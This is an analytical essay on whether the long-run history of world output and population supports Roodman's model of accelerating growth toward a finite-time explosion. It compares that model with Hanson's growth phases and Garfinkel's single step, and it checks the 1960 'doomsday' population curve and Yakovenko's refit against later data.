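### Why 10^−69 is not a forecast

Roodman's model adds chance to the growth curve, but on the preferred fit, the probability that output never explodes to infinity is still about 10^−69.

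The probability of no explosion is only 10^−69 because, in this model, the economy can avoid exploding only by collapsing. With a positive B and a negative δ, output eventually either becomes infinite or decays towards zero. No path levels off or settles into steady growth at 2%. To avoid exploding, the economy would have to shrink until depreciation outweighed reinvestment, which on the preferred estimates happens when GWP is around $69 million, roughly a millionth of its 2019 level. The 10^−69 is the chance that an accumulation of ordinary bad luck causes such a collapse. It doesn't measure the chance that growth stays moderate, as the conventional forecast predicts.

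Even within the model, the probability estimate is unstable. Its standard error is 48 times the estimate, and the probability ranges from 10^−44 to 10^−154 across the four fits. The fit with the latest explosion date gives the lowest probability because it uses annual data, which reduces the estimated noise and makes a run of bad luck less likely.

A forecast depends mainly on the chance that the model is wrong. Someone who gives the model a 50% chance of being right, and expects no explosion if it is wrong, should put the probability of no explosion at about 50%, whether the model's own figure is 10^−69 or 10^−6.

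### The test against exponential growth

Roodman also compared his model with one in which growth is exponential apart from noise. Setting s to zero removes the accelerating part and leaves an equation that Cox proposed for finance in 1975. A likelihood ratio test measures how much worse the model fits the data with this restriction. If the restriction were true, the test statistic would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time. For the preferred series the statistic is 61.7, and for the other three GWP series it is between 39 and 63.

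The test firmly rejects a constant average growth rate from the end of the ice age to 2019, which few people believe in. It does not compare smooth acceleration with a few long periods of exponential growth at different rates, and it cannot show that growth was still accelerating in the last part of the record.

### Changing the data

Early GWP figures could be badly wrong, so Roodman refitted the model twice, first lowering every GWP figure and then raising every one, each by an amount based on its estimated uncertainty. The value for 10,000 BCE changed by a factor of 2.7, the value for 1 CE by a factor of about 2.1, and recent values by about 1%. With the lower figures, B falls to 0.49 and the median explosion year becomes 2050. With the higher ones, B rises to 0.62 and the year becomes 2043.

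The date barely moves because recent output largely determines how far the economy is from infinity, and he left recent output almost unchanged. The check supports the claim that B is above zero, but it provides little evidence about the explosion date, which depends on whether the modern economy still follows the curve.

Using De Long's series instead changes the result more. That series stops in 2000, so Roodman cut his own data off at the same year for a fair comparison. His series then gives a B of 0.60 and a median explosion year of 2031, while De Long's gives a B of 0.52 and a median of 2022, which has already passed. The forecast also depends heavily on recent growth. Adding the figures for 2010 and 2019 to Roodman's series moved the median from 2031 to 2047.

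Additional cases would help more than alternative estimates of the same one. Before 1500 the continents developed largely apart, so each could in principle serve as a separate test. Roodman considered using them this way but gave up the idea. Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that its own series adds little, and the *Atlas of World Population History* has figures for the Americas at only seven dates before and around the arrival of Europeans. His base distribution therefore comes from 35 steps in the history of a single world economy.

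### Results for population and income

Roodman applied the same method to three other series from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The last column of the table shows when the median simulated history explodes if it starts in 10,000 BCE.

| Series | B | Median explosion year, from 2019 | Median explosion year, from 10,000 BCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 0.55 (0.05) | 2047 (8) | 1527 CE |
| World population | 0.56 (0.07) | 2175 (48) | 1831 CE |
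| GWP per person | 1.70 (0.34) | 2028 (5) | 6822 BCE |
| French income per person | 0.95 (0.26) | 2065 (43) | 6674 BCE |

Population and GWP have almost the same B, but their explosion years are 128 years apart because their fitted growth rates differ. For today's population, the fitted equation gives growth of about 1.2% a year, close to the actual rate, so the time left is 1/(0.56 × 0.012), or roughly 150 years. For today's output, the equation gives 7.1% a year, so the time left is much shorter. Treating population as the better measure of humanity's capacity to grow therefore makes the model's explosion year more than a century later.

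Kremer estimated B for population at 1.03 from much the same historical figures, nearly twice Roodman's 0.56. Kremer's data begin in 1 million BCE and end before the recent decades of slower population growth, and he used a different statistical method. The two estimates seem incompatible given their standard errors of 0.08 and 0.07, but those errors don't include the uncertainty from the choice of method and period.

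The fits to income per person are poor, and Roodman puts little weight on them. Incomes hardly moved for most of the record and then rose steeply within a few centuries, so matching the turn takes a high B. With that B, the typical simulated history explodes in the seventh millennium BCE. The equation is also ill-suited to incomes in principle. A society can reinvest output to produce more output, but it can't reinvest income per person in the same way, because the number of people is changing too. A median of 2028 for infinite income is therefore better read as a sign of a misapplied equation than as a forecast. For France there are only 21 observations, and a standard error of 43 years leaves the date almost undetermined.

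### What the extra mathematics achieved

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, responding to a reposted item about the paper from Vox's Future Perfect newsletter, argued that Roodman had fixed a small inconsistency in how people estimate a familiar model. The commenter called the fix useful but said it gave no new insight into whether an explosion would happen. The commenter added that models of early growth generally stop working at some point, and that when Kremer's simple version stopped matching population, he changed the model instead of pondering the mismatch.

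The commenter has a point about the date. The hand calculation with two periods gave a B of 0.61 and an explosion in 2038, and the stochastic calculus gives 0.55 and 2047. The difference is too small to justify changing plans. But unlike a line drawn through points on a graph, the model assigns a probability to every observation, so forecasters can check how improbable the industrial revolution or the recent slowdown would be if the curve were right.

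### How to read an impossible infinity

Roodman takes seriously the simplest response, that the best model of the past may be wrong about the future. Technology may have limits. He notes that aeronautics advanced far more in the half century before the first Moon landing and the Boeing 747 than in the half century after. But growth has slowed and recovered before, and he doesn't think anyone can yet tell a permanent slowdown from a pause of a century or so.

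His own reading draws on Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who fitted similar curves to population and output in 2001. They argued that infinities never occur in nature, but that an infinity in a model foreshadows an important transition. A model may work well within one range and fail outside it, because something it left out has begun to matter. Classical physics, for example, fails near the speed of light. Roodman suggests three things that his model of economic growth leaves out.

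One is delay, which the equation leaves out by assuming people invent, invest and spread new techniques in infinitely many tiny steps, with no time in between. That may be a fair approximation when growth is 1% a year, but not when it is 1% an hour. Real delays would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. Roodman speculates that if AI systems do the accounting a century from now, they may count the welfare of artificial minds as part of GWP.

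The model also leaves out choice. It fixes the rate at which people turn output into further growth, but people who saw the economy transforming around them would change how much they saved, consumed and invested. Assuming constant rates does little harm in a model where growth stabilizes, but is hard to defend when growth keeps accelerating.

The last is nature. Production uses up energy and materials, and the Sun and the Earth's interior supply usable energy at a limited rate. In a model that includes resources growth can deplete, an explosion can turn into a crash. Roodman concludes that we shouldn't reject every model of accelerating growth just because a model without resources goes to infinity.

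These corrections remove less of the forecast than one might expect. On the preferred fit, growth reaches 30% a year when GWP is about 13 times its 2019 level. Without further shocks, that happens about six years before GWP becomes infinite. Delays in spreading inventions could easily prevent the last few doublings but would not obviously prevent the first few. The 7.1% growth rate that the equation already assigns to 2019 is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the forecast than the laws of physics are.

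The idea that an infinity foreshadows a transition also gives little indication of what kind to expect. The 1960 population curve reaches infinity in November 2026. A transition did come, but it was a gradual fall in birth rates that began decades earlier, and world population in 2024 was about 8.2 billion. Johansen and Sornette wrote of an abrupt change of regime, but population growth has not changed that abruptly since the 1960s.

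Roodman takes the infinities only as a sign that the human system tends to diverge from any steady path, upward or downward, and he concludes that forecasters should consider a wider range of futures. The data support that reading only as far as they support the equation, because in the equation any positive B combined with depreciation produces a system that must explode or decay. The estimate of B would be positive even if growth had jumped a few times between long steady periods instead of accelerating smoothly, since larger economies would still have grown faster than smaller ones.

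## The rival reading: separate growth phases or a single step

A single jump in the growth rate can produce a positive B. For example, an economy might grow at 0.05% a year while its output rises from 1 to 100, then at 2% a year while its output rises from 100 to 10,000. Size has no effect on growth within either period. But the hand calculation used earlier pairs growth of 0.05% with a mean output of 10, and growth of 2% with a mean output of 1,000, which gives a B of 0.80. The time-left formula then puts an explosion 62 years away.

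The smooth curve has two main alternatives. Robin Hanson divides history into several long phases of roughly constant growth and thinks another could follow. Ben Garfinkel finds good evidence for only one change in growth since farming became established, and dates it to around the industrial revolution.

### Hanson's growth phases

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) fitted growth phases to 54 estimates of world output over two million years, most of them from De Long. For the years before 10,000 BCE, Hanson instead used a genetic estimate of about 10,000 people two million years ago and, for a later date, the 1984 estimate of half a million people that Roodman rejected.

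Hanson's first model adds up several quantities that each grow exponentially. Suppose an old sector of size 100 doubles every 900 years, and a new sector of size 1 doubles every 60 years. The total's growth rate is the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by their sizes. It starts at 0.09% a year, reaches 0.6% after 427 years, when the sectors are equal in size, and then approaches 1.2%. The total accelerates because the faster sector becomes a larger part of it, even though each sector's growth rate stays constant.

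A plain sum leaves no control over how abrupt the change is, so Hanson also tried a more flexible formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) form:

total = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the old and new sectors. The growth rate of the total is still an average of the two sectors' growth rates, but the weights are x^a and y^a. When a is 1, the total is the plain sum x + y. A larger a makes the change sharper, as when the new way of living displaces the old one, and a smaller a makes it more gradual, as when the two help each other.

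| Growth phase | Doubling time, sum of four terms | Became the largest term | Doubling time, CES with three terms | Became the largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The plain sum needs a fourth term, with a doubling time of 58 years, that corresponds to no obvious period of history. Hanson thought this term was needed only because the change from farming to industry was too slow for a simple sum to fit. The CES version doesn't need it. The fitted value of a is 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. Hanson preferred the CES version, although the two fit almost equally well, with average errors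 of 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the CES version. His best hyperbolic curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

With an a of 0.094, the transition to industry is very slow. Under Hanson's constants, the weight on industry takes about 430 years to rise from 10% to 90%, from roughly 1805 to 2235. A plain sum of exponentials with the same doubling times would take 40 years. The model therefore implies growth of about 5.5% a year in 2020 and 7.7% in 2100, before any new phase begins. GWP actually grew by 3.5% a year in the 2010s. So although this is the best-known model of separate phases, it describes the past two centuries and the next two as one long acceleration, and the recent slowdown is a problem for both this model and Roodman's curve.

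Hanson's simplest explanation for why faster growth did not start earlier is that a new phase needs an economy of some minimum size, density or technical level. Alternatively, the number of chances to discover a new phase may rise with the size of the economy, which is the reason for counting time in doublings of output. He also expected a new phase to exist on a small scale long before it affected total output. For example, the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double.

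Roodman objects that a sum of exponentials has little theory behind it. Read literally, it implies that the processes behind every later revolution were already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, and took different lengths of time to grow large enough to notice. The terms depend only on the date, so in the model a plague or an invention in one century has no effect on later centuries. Hanson's appeal to minimum scale would answer this, but the equation he fitted doesn't include it.

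### Extrapolating the next phase

Hanson forecast the next phase by assuming it would resemble earlier ones in how much growth speeds up and how far output rises before the phase begins. In the CES version, farming grew 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry 144 times as fast as farming. He took a third ratio from biology. The largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years over the past 550 million years, so hunting grew 152 times as fast as brains had. Dividing industry's 6.3-year doubling time by the three ratios gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.3 and 2.2 weeks for the next phase.

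Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The precision disappears under other reasonable choices.

| Doubling time of the industrial phase | Speed-up applied | Next doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (CES version) | 144 to 246 times | 1.3 to 2.3 weeks |
| 15 years (sum of four terms) | 4 to 267 times | 20 days to 4 years |
| 19 years (recorded from 2000 to 2019) | 48 times, the step up from farming | 5 months |
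| 28 years (growth of 2.5% a year) | 32 times, the step up from farming | 10 months |

The first two rows are Hanson's, and the last two apply his method to slower estimates of industrial growth. A slower industrial phase lengthens the forecast doubling time because the method starts from that phase's growth rate and also uses the step up to that rate to estimate the size of the next step. A doubling time of four years means growth of 19% a year, below the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

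The small number of cases is a more basic problem. If the logarithms of the speed-ups are normally distributed, the two economic ratios in the CES version give a 95% range for the next doubling time of 49 minutes to 12 years, and the upper end would be a slowdown. Adding the brain ratio narrows the range to between three days and eight weeks. Most of the apparent precision therefore depends on treating the evolution of animal brains as an earlier phase of the economy. Hanson himself noted that brain growth is not directly comparable, since it is not obviously growth in output.

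The date of the next phase is no more certain. In the CES version, output doubled about 8.9 times during the hunting phase and 7.6 times during the farming phase. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as hunting, the next phase would have arrived in 1996, and if it had lasted for as many as farming, in 1976. Hanson got later dates by using the brain phase, which gives 2072, or by counting only the doublings that occur while a phase is the largest term, which gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. When he refitted the CES version to data ending in 1900, the date at which industry overtakes farming moved from 2020 to about 2060, so he trusted the growth rates more than the timing.

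Roodman's series gives similar results. Output doubled 8.9 times between 10,000 BCE and 1820, and has doubled 6.6 times since. If the industrial phase has as many doublings as the farming phase, 2.2 remain. This projection is based on a single completed phase. The industrial phase would end around 2063 if output grows 3.5% a year, around 2081 at 2.5%, and around 2115 at 1.6%.

Hanson's forecast changed as his model changed. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post from June 1998, Hanson (1998) gave a doubling time of between one month and four years, close to the range from the four-term sum. In the revised paper, he concluded that a dramatic change within a century was likely, with a doubling time perhaps as short as two weeks. In another version of the abstract, he wrote only that the record "weakly suggests" a new phase with a doubling time in days, which is suitably cautious given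 only two or three past cases.

Hanson's phases also resemble the smooth curve more than they seem to. In the CES version, the doubling time halved 15.1 times between hunting and industry while output doubled 16.5 times, and the ratio gives an average scale effect of 0.92. If phases keep speeding up in this regular way, growth is superexponential overall and output also reaches infinity in finite time. For example, if each phase is 150 times as fast as the last and brings eight doublings, a phase with a two-week doubling time lasts 16 weeks, and the next lasts 18 hours. Roodman makes the same point about a cascade of revolutions. Hanson did not extend the series that far because he expected growth to meet physical limits within a few decades of the next transition.

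This also explains why a simple graph cannot settle the matter. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) takes no considered view, but reports that the industrial revolution looks almost perfectly on trend in a crude log-log plot of doubling time against output. Two jumps of similar proportions would produce the same pattern.

### Garfinkel's single step

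*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* tests the narrower claim that, from the start of farming until the 20th century, the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the world economy. Garfinkel calls this the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis. He argues that we can't test it using growth since 1700, because everyone agrees that growth sped up around the industrial revolution. The rival accounts differ over whether growth was already speeding up before then. If a larger population had been producing faster growth all along, the effect should be visible between the start of farming and the industrial revolution.

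Roodman's population series shows how little of it is visible.

| Period | Population growth per year |
|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004% |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.058% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 CE | 0.046% |
| 1000–1500 CE | 0.10% |
| 1500–1820 CE | 0.27% |

Population growth rose sharply after 5000 BCE, fluctuated for 6,500 years, and rose again after 1500 CE. Population was about four times as large between 1000 and 1500 CE as in the last millennium BCE, yet it grew slightly more slowly. Many of these figures are little better than guesses, so the table is poor evidence for or against a trend.

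Garfinkel fitted the same equation as Kremer and Roodman to the standard population estimates, starting in 10,000 BCE and adding later observations one at a time. B was not significantly above 0 until the data extended to about 1750. For data ending in 1700, its 95% range ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes the proportional case, B = 1, but includes exponential growth, B = 0.

If longer periods get more weight, as in some of Kremer's regressions, B is significantly above 0 for most of the record, though still below 1. But that result depends mainly on one observation, the very slow growth from 10,000 to 5000 BCE. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from 0 until roughly the industrial revolution. That observation covers the start of farming, so a jump in growth at that time would explain it as well as a continuous trend would.

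Garfinkel also compared an exponential curve with a hyperbolic one, and the exponential curve fit the population estimates better from 5000 BCE until a couple of centuries before the industrial revolution. He distrusts these estimates, so he took the result only as a sign that the pre-industrial record gives the hyperbolic story almost no support, not as a refutation.

He called Hanson's three exponentials the neatest alternative, but thought it more likely that growth in each earlier era was messy, hard to describe, and below some rough ceiling. He guessed that human evolution and changes in climate explain most of the rises and falls in forager populations.

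### Christiano's objections

Paul Christiano accepted that the data for 1 to 1500 CE are too noisy to show acceleration, but argued that people should therefore mostly fall back on what they believed before looking at them. He thought this prior belief should be in continuous acceleration. His reasons concerned the number of parameters, the years after 1500, and the source of the belief in revolutions.

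A model with more adjustable constants, or parameters, can fit almost any data better, so its better fit is weaker evidence for it. Christiano made this point in terms of probability. Even if "three exponentials" and "continuous acceleration" are equally likely before anyone looks at the data, "three exponentials" allows many more combinations of dates and rates, so each combination starts with a smaller share of the probability. The next table shows how many constants each model needs once the starting level of output is known, including one for the size of the noise.

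| Model | Constants | What they are |
|---|---|---|
| Simple accelerating curve | 3 | Pace, B, noise |
| Roodman's model | 4 | Pace, B, depreciation, noise |
| One sudden step | 4 | Two growth rates, date, noise |
| One gradual step | 5 | The same, plus the length of the transition |
| Either of Hanson's fits | 8 | Growth rates, relative sizes of the terms, any CES powers, noise |

The objection applies to Hanson's model but hardly to Garfinkel's, because a single step needs no more constants than Roodman's equation to describe growth since the start of settled farming.

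Even Hanson's fits can't be rejected just because they use more constants than the simple curve. A common rule, the Bayesian information criterion, requires each extra constant to raise the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the data) by half the logarithm of the number of observations. With 54 observations, that is about 2 per constant, or roughly 10 for Hanson's five extra constants. If we treat his average errors, 1.8% for his fits and 10% for the simple curve, as the spreads of independent errors, the gain is about 54 × ln(10/1.8), or 93, far more than the rule requires.

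But the errors are not independent. Hanson reported that his main errors come from fluctuations lasting 500 to 1,500 years, so neighbouring observations repeat much of the same information. His hyperbolic curve also cannot recover from a bad millennium, while in Roodman's model a shock carries forward into later growth. Christiano tried fitting joined exponentials to artificial histories from random models of continuous growth, which have no phases, and found that they often seemed to fit well there too. This is a better argument than the parameter count because it shows that the apparent phases could come from chance. He described the exercise only informally, so others can't check how often the exponentials fit well.

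His second reason was that three exponentials fit the years after 1500 terribly, the only years for which Garfinkel considers the data at all reliable. Hanson's results support this point. His sum of three exponentials fitted visibly worse than his sum of four, and the CES version needed a transition lasting centuries. Growth in Roodman's GWP series also sped up again after 1950, which does not look like a single switch.

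Garfinkel answered that a phase transition need not be quick or follow a neat formula, especially for the whole world, since industry reached different countries at different times. The data are also less reliable than they look. As late as the 1970s, he recalled, estimates of China's population at the time differed by up to 15%. He added that the spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas after 1500 raised population for reasons that may have nothing to do with the usual process of growth. These are fair points, but they make the hypothesis harder to test, because a transition that can last for centuries and take any shape rules out very little.

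In his third objection, Christiano suspected that people take three exponentials seriously only because of a folk sense that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were abrupt. Garfinkel had dismissed the ancient population figures as guesswork, so Christiano thought Garfinkel could not use the same kind of guesswork to propose his own hypothesis. Garfinkel agreed that it was reasonable to ask how much weight historians' narratives deserve. He pointed out that historians draw on much more than estimates of world output, but admitted that their evidence is far from great and that they disagree on many issues.

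Christiano and Garfinkel disagreed less about farming. Christiano agreed that total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow, so growth could change sharply once the amount they grew became large. He saw no equally simple reason for a jump at the industrial revolution. Garfinkel had listed seven ways farming and industrial societies differ, from energy sources to schooling. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden jump less plausible, unless something made all seven change together. Garfinkel thought that all seven did change within a few centuries of each other, and that we can believe this without knowing why.

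### Roodman's objections and Garfinkel's answers

Roodman objected that the debate should be about whether B exceeds 0, not whether it equals 1, and this applies directly to Garfinkel's regression. The regression's range for B, −0.2 to 0.5, rules out proportional growth, but most of it lies above 0, where the curve still reaches infinity. Roodman's own estimate for population, 0.56, is just above that range. The record before 1700 is too weak to tell exponential growth from a moderate scale effect. Garfinkel called Roodman's criticism completely valid and agreed that B > 0 is the more important hypothesis. He said he had begun with B = 1 and never fully revised the document.

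Roodman's point that a curve cannot be tested without an error model also applied to Garfinkel's hypothesis. Garfinkel accepted this as well and proposed a test. Given accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a plausible treatment of random shocks, he would call the record consistent with the hypothesis only if the estimate of B were not significantly below 0.5. His existing estimate, which assumed normally distributed errors, is close to that borderline, and he conceded that Roodman's method might give a different answer.

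Garfinkel and Roodman disagreed more about the purpose of the exercise. Garfinkel wanted to know whether Kremer's theory explains the industrial revolution, so he left out the years the theory is supposed to explain. Roodman wanted to extrapolate, and Garfinkel agreed that discarding the modern data would waste information for that purpose. This accounts for much of the apparent conflict between their results, since B can be clearly positive over the full 12,000 years even if it is indistinguishable from 0 in the data before 1700.

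Roodman also conceded that growth quite plausibly accelerates in episodes, partly because output in 1820 was surprisingly high by his own model. He gave significant weight to the possibility that all the episodes are in the past. His remaining objection was that he had seen no simple set of equations that produces growth in bursts and in which the economy's present state determines its next change.

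Garfinkel gives a partial answer in his addendum on phase transitions. Economists have built two-sector models, for example, in which industry overtakes farming once technology reaches a certain level, and growth then speeds up. Such models show that a phase transition can follow from ordinary economic assumptions, though Garfinkel doesn't necessarily believe any of the models. They typically describe one transition, not a repeating series, so they support his single step better than Hanson's forecast of another transition.

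The rest of the addendum relies on history instead of curve fitting. Most prominent economic historians, as far as Garfinkel can tell, describe a change in how growth worked. A disproportionate share of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technical progress in the same period. That is odd if population drives invention. Countries of similar size have also grown at very different rates in modern times, as North and South Korea did, so barriers unrelated to size can hold growth back for decades, and removing them can let it speed up.

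Christiano was not persuaded by the argument from Britain. In Roodman's model, random variation can shift a takeoff by around 500 years, so a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China would not be surprising. After Garfinkel presented evidence that China's expansion before 1800 came mainly from new crops and new farmland, Christiano accepted that the expansion was probably a blip, but still thought China might well have been innovating and growing rapidly again within 500 years. Because the smooth model allows this much variation in timing, it is consistent with nearly any national history and does little to explain why the industrial revolution happened where and when it did.

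### Later statistical comparisons

A fair test would fit a smooth curve, a single step and a series of phases to the same data, treat shocks and measurement error the same way in each, and compare how probable the data are under each. Neither side ran such a test. Roodman tested his curve against constant growth, and Garfinkel compared curves without modelling how shocks persist. Christiano predicted that Roodman's model would beat joined exponentials on China's population history, the one long series he thought informative on its own, but he did not test this.

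The most relevant recent work compares different models over a much shorter period. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) studies total factor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. The paper finds strong evidence across countries and periods that productivity rises by constant amounts, rather than by the constant percentage that growth theory usually assumes. The additive model was favoured in a Bayesian comparison even when it started with a low probability. In the equation used here, constant amounts correspond to a B of −1.

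This finding counts against two of the readings. If productivity grows additively, its percentage growth rate falls between transitions, so growth within a "phase" is not really exponential. The productivity of modern economies also shows no sign of a positive scale effect. But total output also depends on population and capital, and the comparison does not cover the 12,000-year record. It leaves open whether a rare change could raise the size of the yearly increments.

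### What each reading implies

| Reading of the record | Growth from here |
|---|---|
| Smooth acceleration | Returns to a rising path and becomes explosive within decades |
| A series of phases | Continues much as now, then jumps to a far higher rate at an uncertain date |
| One completed step | Continues much as now, with no further jump |
| One S-shaped rise | Slows towards zero as the important inventions run out |

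A commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* proposed a single step in the form of an S-curve, arguing that the number of transformative inventions is finite and that people discovered most of them in the past 200 years. The early part of an S-curve looks like acceleration, so the long record alone does not rule out this reading.

Rejecting the smooth curve removes one argument that growth will accelerate in the future, and roughly when, but it does not show that the growth rate has settled for good. Someone who believes in two sudden jumps still has to estimate the chance of a third. Garfinkel thought a natural outside view would put the chance of at least one more above 50%, though below what the hyperbolic curve implies. That figure has no deadline, so it is compatible with the much lower chances of an acceleration by 2100 calculated earlier from the same two events.

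The direction of the past jumps is only weak evidence that the next change will also be a speed-up. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, the blog where Hanson writes, pointed out that three changes in the same direction are not statistically significant even at the 10% level. If speeding up and slowing down were equally likely, three speed-ups in a row would happen one time in eight. Without the brain phase there are only two speed-ups, which would happen in a row one time in four. Another commenter replied that the three most recent changes had all been to much faster growth, which seemed enough to make another such change more likely than not.

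*A note on historical economic growth*, a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, considers what would change if better data ruled out smooth acceleration. Karnofsky, who worked with Roodman at Open Philanthropy, gives as his best guess that a replacement forecast would look like Hanson's and still show a good chance of explosive growth this century. He admits that there is no strong reason for phases to follow a regular pattern. The economic theory behind his expectations for AI would not change, but it would have less support from history. He also uses the historical record for a more modest purpose, to answer people who demand exceptional proof of any departure from steady growth, and a history of sudden jumps does that nearly as well as a smooth curve.

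Christiano was similarly cautious, concluding from historical extrapolation only that "maybe, maybe not" growth would accelerate rapidly soon. He did not think this conclusion would change much even if he lost every argument with Garfinkel. He treated acceleration as random, with a significant chance of occurring during each doubling of output, and allowed a higher chance of stagnation after several decades of slowing growth.

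The readings differ most over what the present slowdown means. On the smooth curve, an economy of today's size should already be growing at about 7% a year, so every further decade of 3% growth counts against it. Someone who believes in separate phases learns much less from the same decade. Hanson illustrated a transition by imagining a new phase with a doubling time of 2.3 weeks that first becomes noticeable in 2041. It raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its usual level in 2040 and by 6% of that level in 2041. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. A real transition might be far slower, but on this reading, forecasters should expect to see ordinary growth if no jump is coming, and also until shortly before a jump if one is.

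## Testing the fits on the years they did not see

An out-of-sample test is harder for a curve to pass than a test of how closely it matches the data it was fitted to. The forecaster fits the curve to the years up to some date, extends it, and compares the extension with later years. The quick way is to leave the recent part of the record out of the fit, but the forecaster already knew what happened in those years when choosing the equation. The stricter way is to publish a forecast and wait. The best-known long-run growth forecast old enough to check this way is the population curve of 1960.

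### The 1960 curve after 1960

Von Foerster and colleagues published their constants, so anyone can calculate their curve's values for later years. The table compares these values with the population figures Roodman collected. The fourth column shows a simple baseline, exponential growth from the 1960 population at 1.85% a year, the average rate of the 1950s.

| Year | Recorded population (billion) | 1960 curve (billion) | Exponential rival (billion) | Recorded growth | Growth on the 1960 curve |
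|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.04 | 2.79 | 3.04 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 1968 | 3.54 | 3.17 | 3.53 | 2.1% | 1.7% |
| 1975 | 4.07 | 3.59 | 4.02 | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 5.01 | 4.66 | 5.01 | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| 1993 | 5.52 | 5.47 | 5.60 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| 2000 | 6.08 | 6.89 | 6.38 | 1.3% | 3.7% |
| 2010 | 6.87 | 10.9 | 7.68 | 1.2% | 5.9% |
| 2019 | 7.62 | 23.2 | 9.07 | 1.1% | 13% |

The curve underestimated world population for three decades. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two progress checks published in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). On Roodman's figures, population was 13% above the curve in 1975 and 7% above it in 1987. The curve overtook population around 1993, and the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation's accuracy began to falter that year. By 2019 the curve was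 at three times the actual population.

The curve stayed within 14% for 33 years, but plain exponential growth was more accurate at every later date in the table except 1993, when their errors differed by less than a percentage point. The curve's early success was therefore no evidence that growth was accelerating.

The failure also appeared much sooner in growth rates than in population totals. From the mid-1970s, recorded growth stayed below the rate the curve required, but population had built up such a lead over the curve in the 1960s that the failure took nearly 20 years to appear in the totals. Growth rates are therefore the better first check on an accelerating curve.

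*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) points out that population should have been doubling every five years by 2016. On 13 October 2026, a month before the predicted date, the curve had reached about two trillion people. The actual number was around 8.3 billion, according to a UN figure cited that day in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The margin of ±5.5 years technically allows the explosion to come as late as 2032, but with the same constants, that would require about 33 billion people now.

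The UN's 2024 projections put current growth at a little over 0.8% a year, well under half the 1968 peak. If B were still 1.01, the time-left formula would give more than 120 years at 0.8% growth. Even that result overstates how well the curve fits, because the formula assumes the growth rate will rise, and it is falling.

The original paper predicted that the human population would approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millennia". Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, thinks its larger point was that extrapolation fails for systems that adapt and regulate themselves (*Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation*, 2026). On that reading, the failed date supports von Foerster. It is still evidence that a good fit over 2,000 years is not enough to justify a forecast, because the fit looked excellent in 1960 and birth rates began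 to fall soon afterwards.

### Yakovenko's re-analysis

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko later fitted population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and concluded that growth was hyperbolic, but only from about 1700 to 2000.

He used one equation with two sets of constants:

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

When the population N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential, but as N becomes large the second term dominates and growth becomes hyperbolic. In the terms used earlier, this equation adds a constant positive growth rate to a curve with B = 1.

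For the years before 1700, T is 2,800 years, so population grew by about 0.036% a year at first and took 2,800 years to multiply by 2.7. The abstract gives 2,080 years, apparently by mistake, since the body uses 2,800 throughout and the other constants agree only with that figure. Growth was close to exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BCE and then slowly accelerated. If that first curve had continued, about 0.8 billion people would be alive today.

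Around 1693, a second set of constants takes over, with C about a quarter as large. Once the second term dominates, a population of a given size adds roughly four times as many people a year. This curve follows the data closely until 2000 and reaches infinity in 2030. Yakovenko attributes the switch to industrialisation and fossil fuels, citing a nearly straight-line relationship between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence, because any two quantities that rise steeply over the same three centuries will tend to show a similar relationship.

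A break around 1700 is hard to reconcile with a single smooth curve for the whole record, which is what Roodman and Kremer fitted. It agrees better with Garfinkel's view that the way growth worked changed around the industrial revolution, although here growth accelerates on both sides of the break. The early exponential stretch is less certain because it depends on which ancient population figures one uses. Yakovenko took his from a newer version of the HYDE database, and his curve gives about 49 million people in 3000 BCE, while Roodman's series, which follows McEvedy and Jones, has 14 million.

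After 2000, population falls below the second curve. Yakovenko handles this with a device from quantum physics called an avoided crossing, which bends the curve away from infinity. Near the peak, his formula is approximately:

population = 263 billion / √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

Population then peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The formula depends only on the square of the distance from 2030, so the decline must mirror the rise, and population is the same in 2062 as in 1998. Data up to 2023 could not have shown this, because the decline had not begun. Yakovenko argues on physical grounds that growth cannot keep speeding up once it changes society within a human lifetime. That might explain why acceleration stopped, but not why population should fall as fast as it rose.

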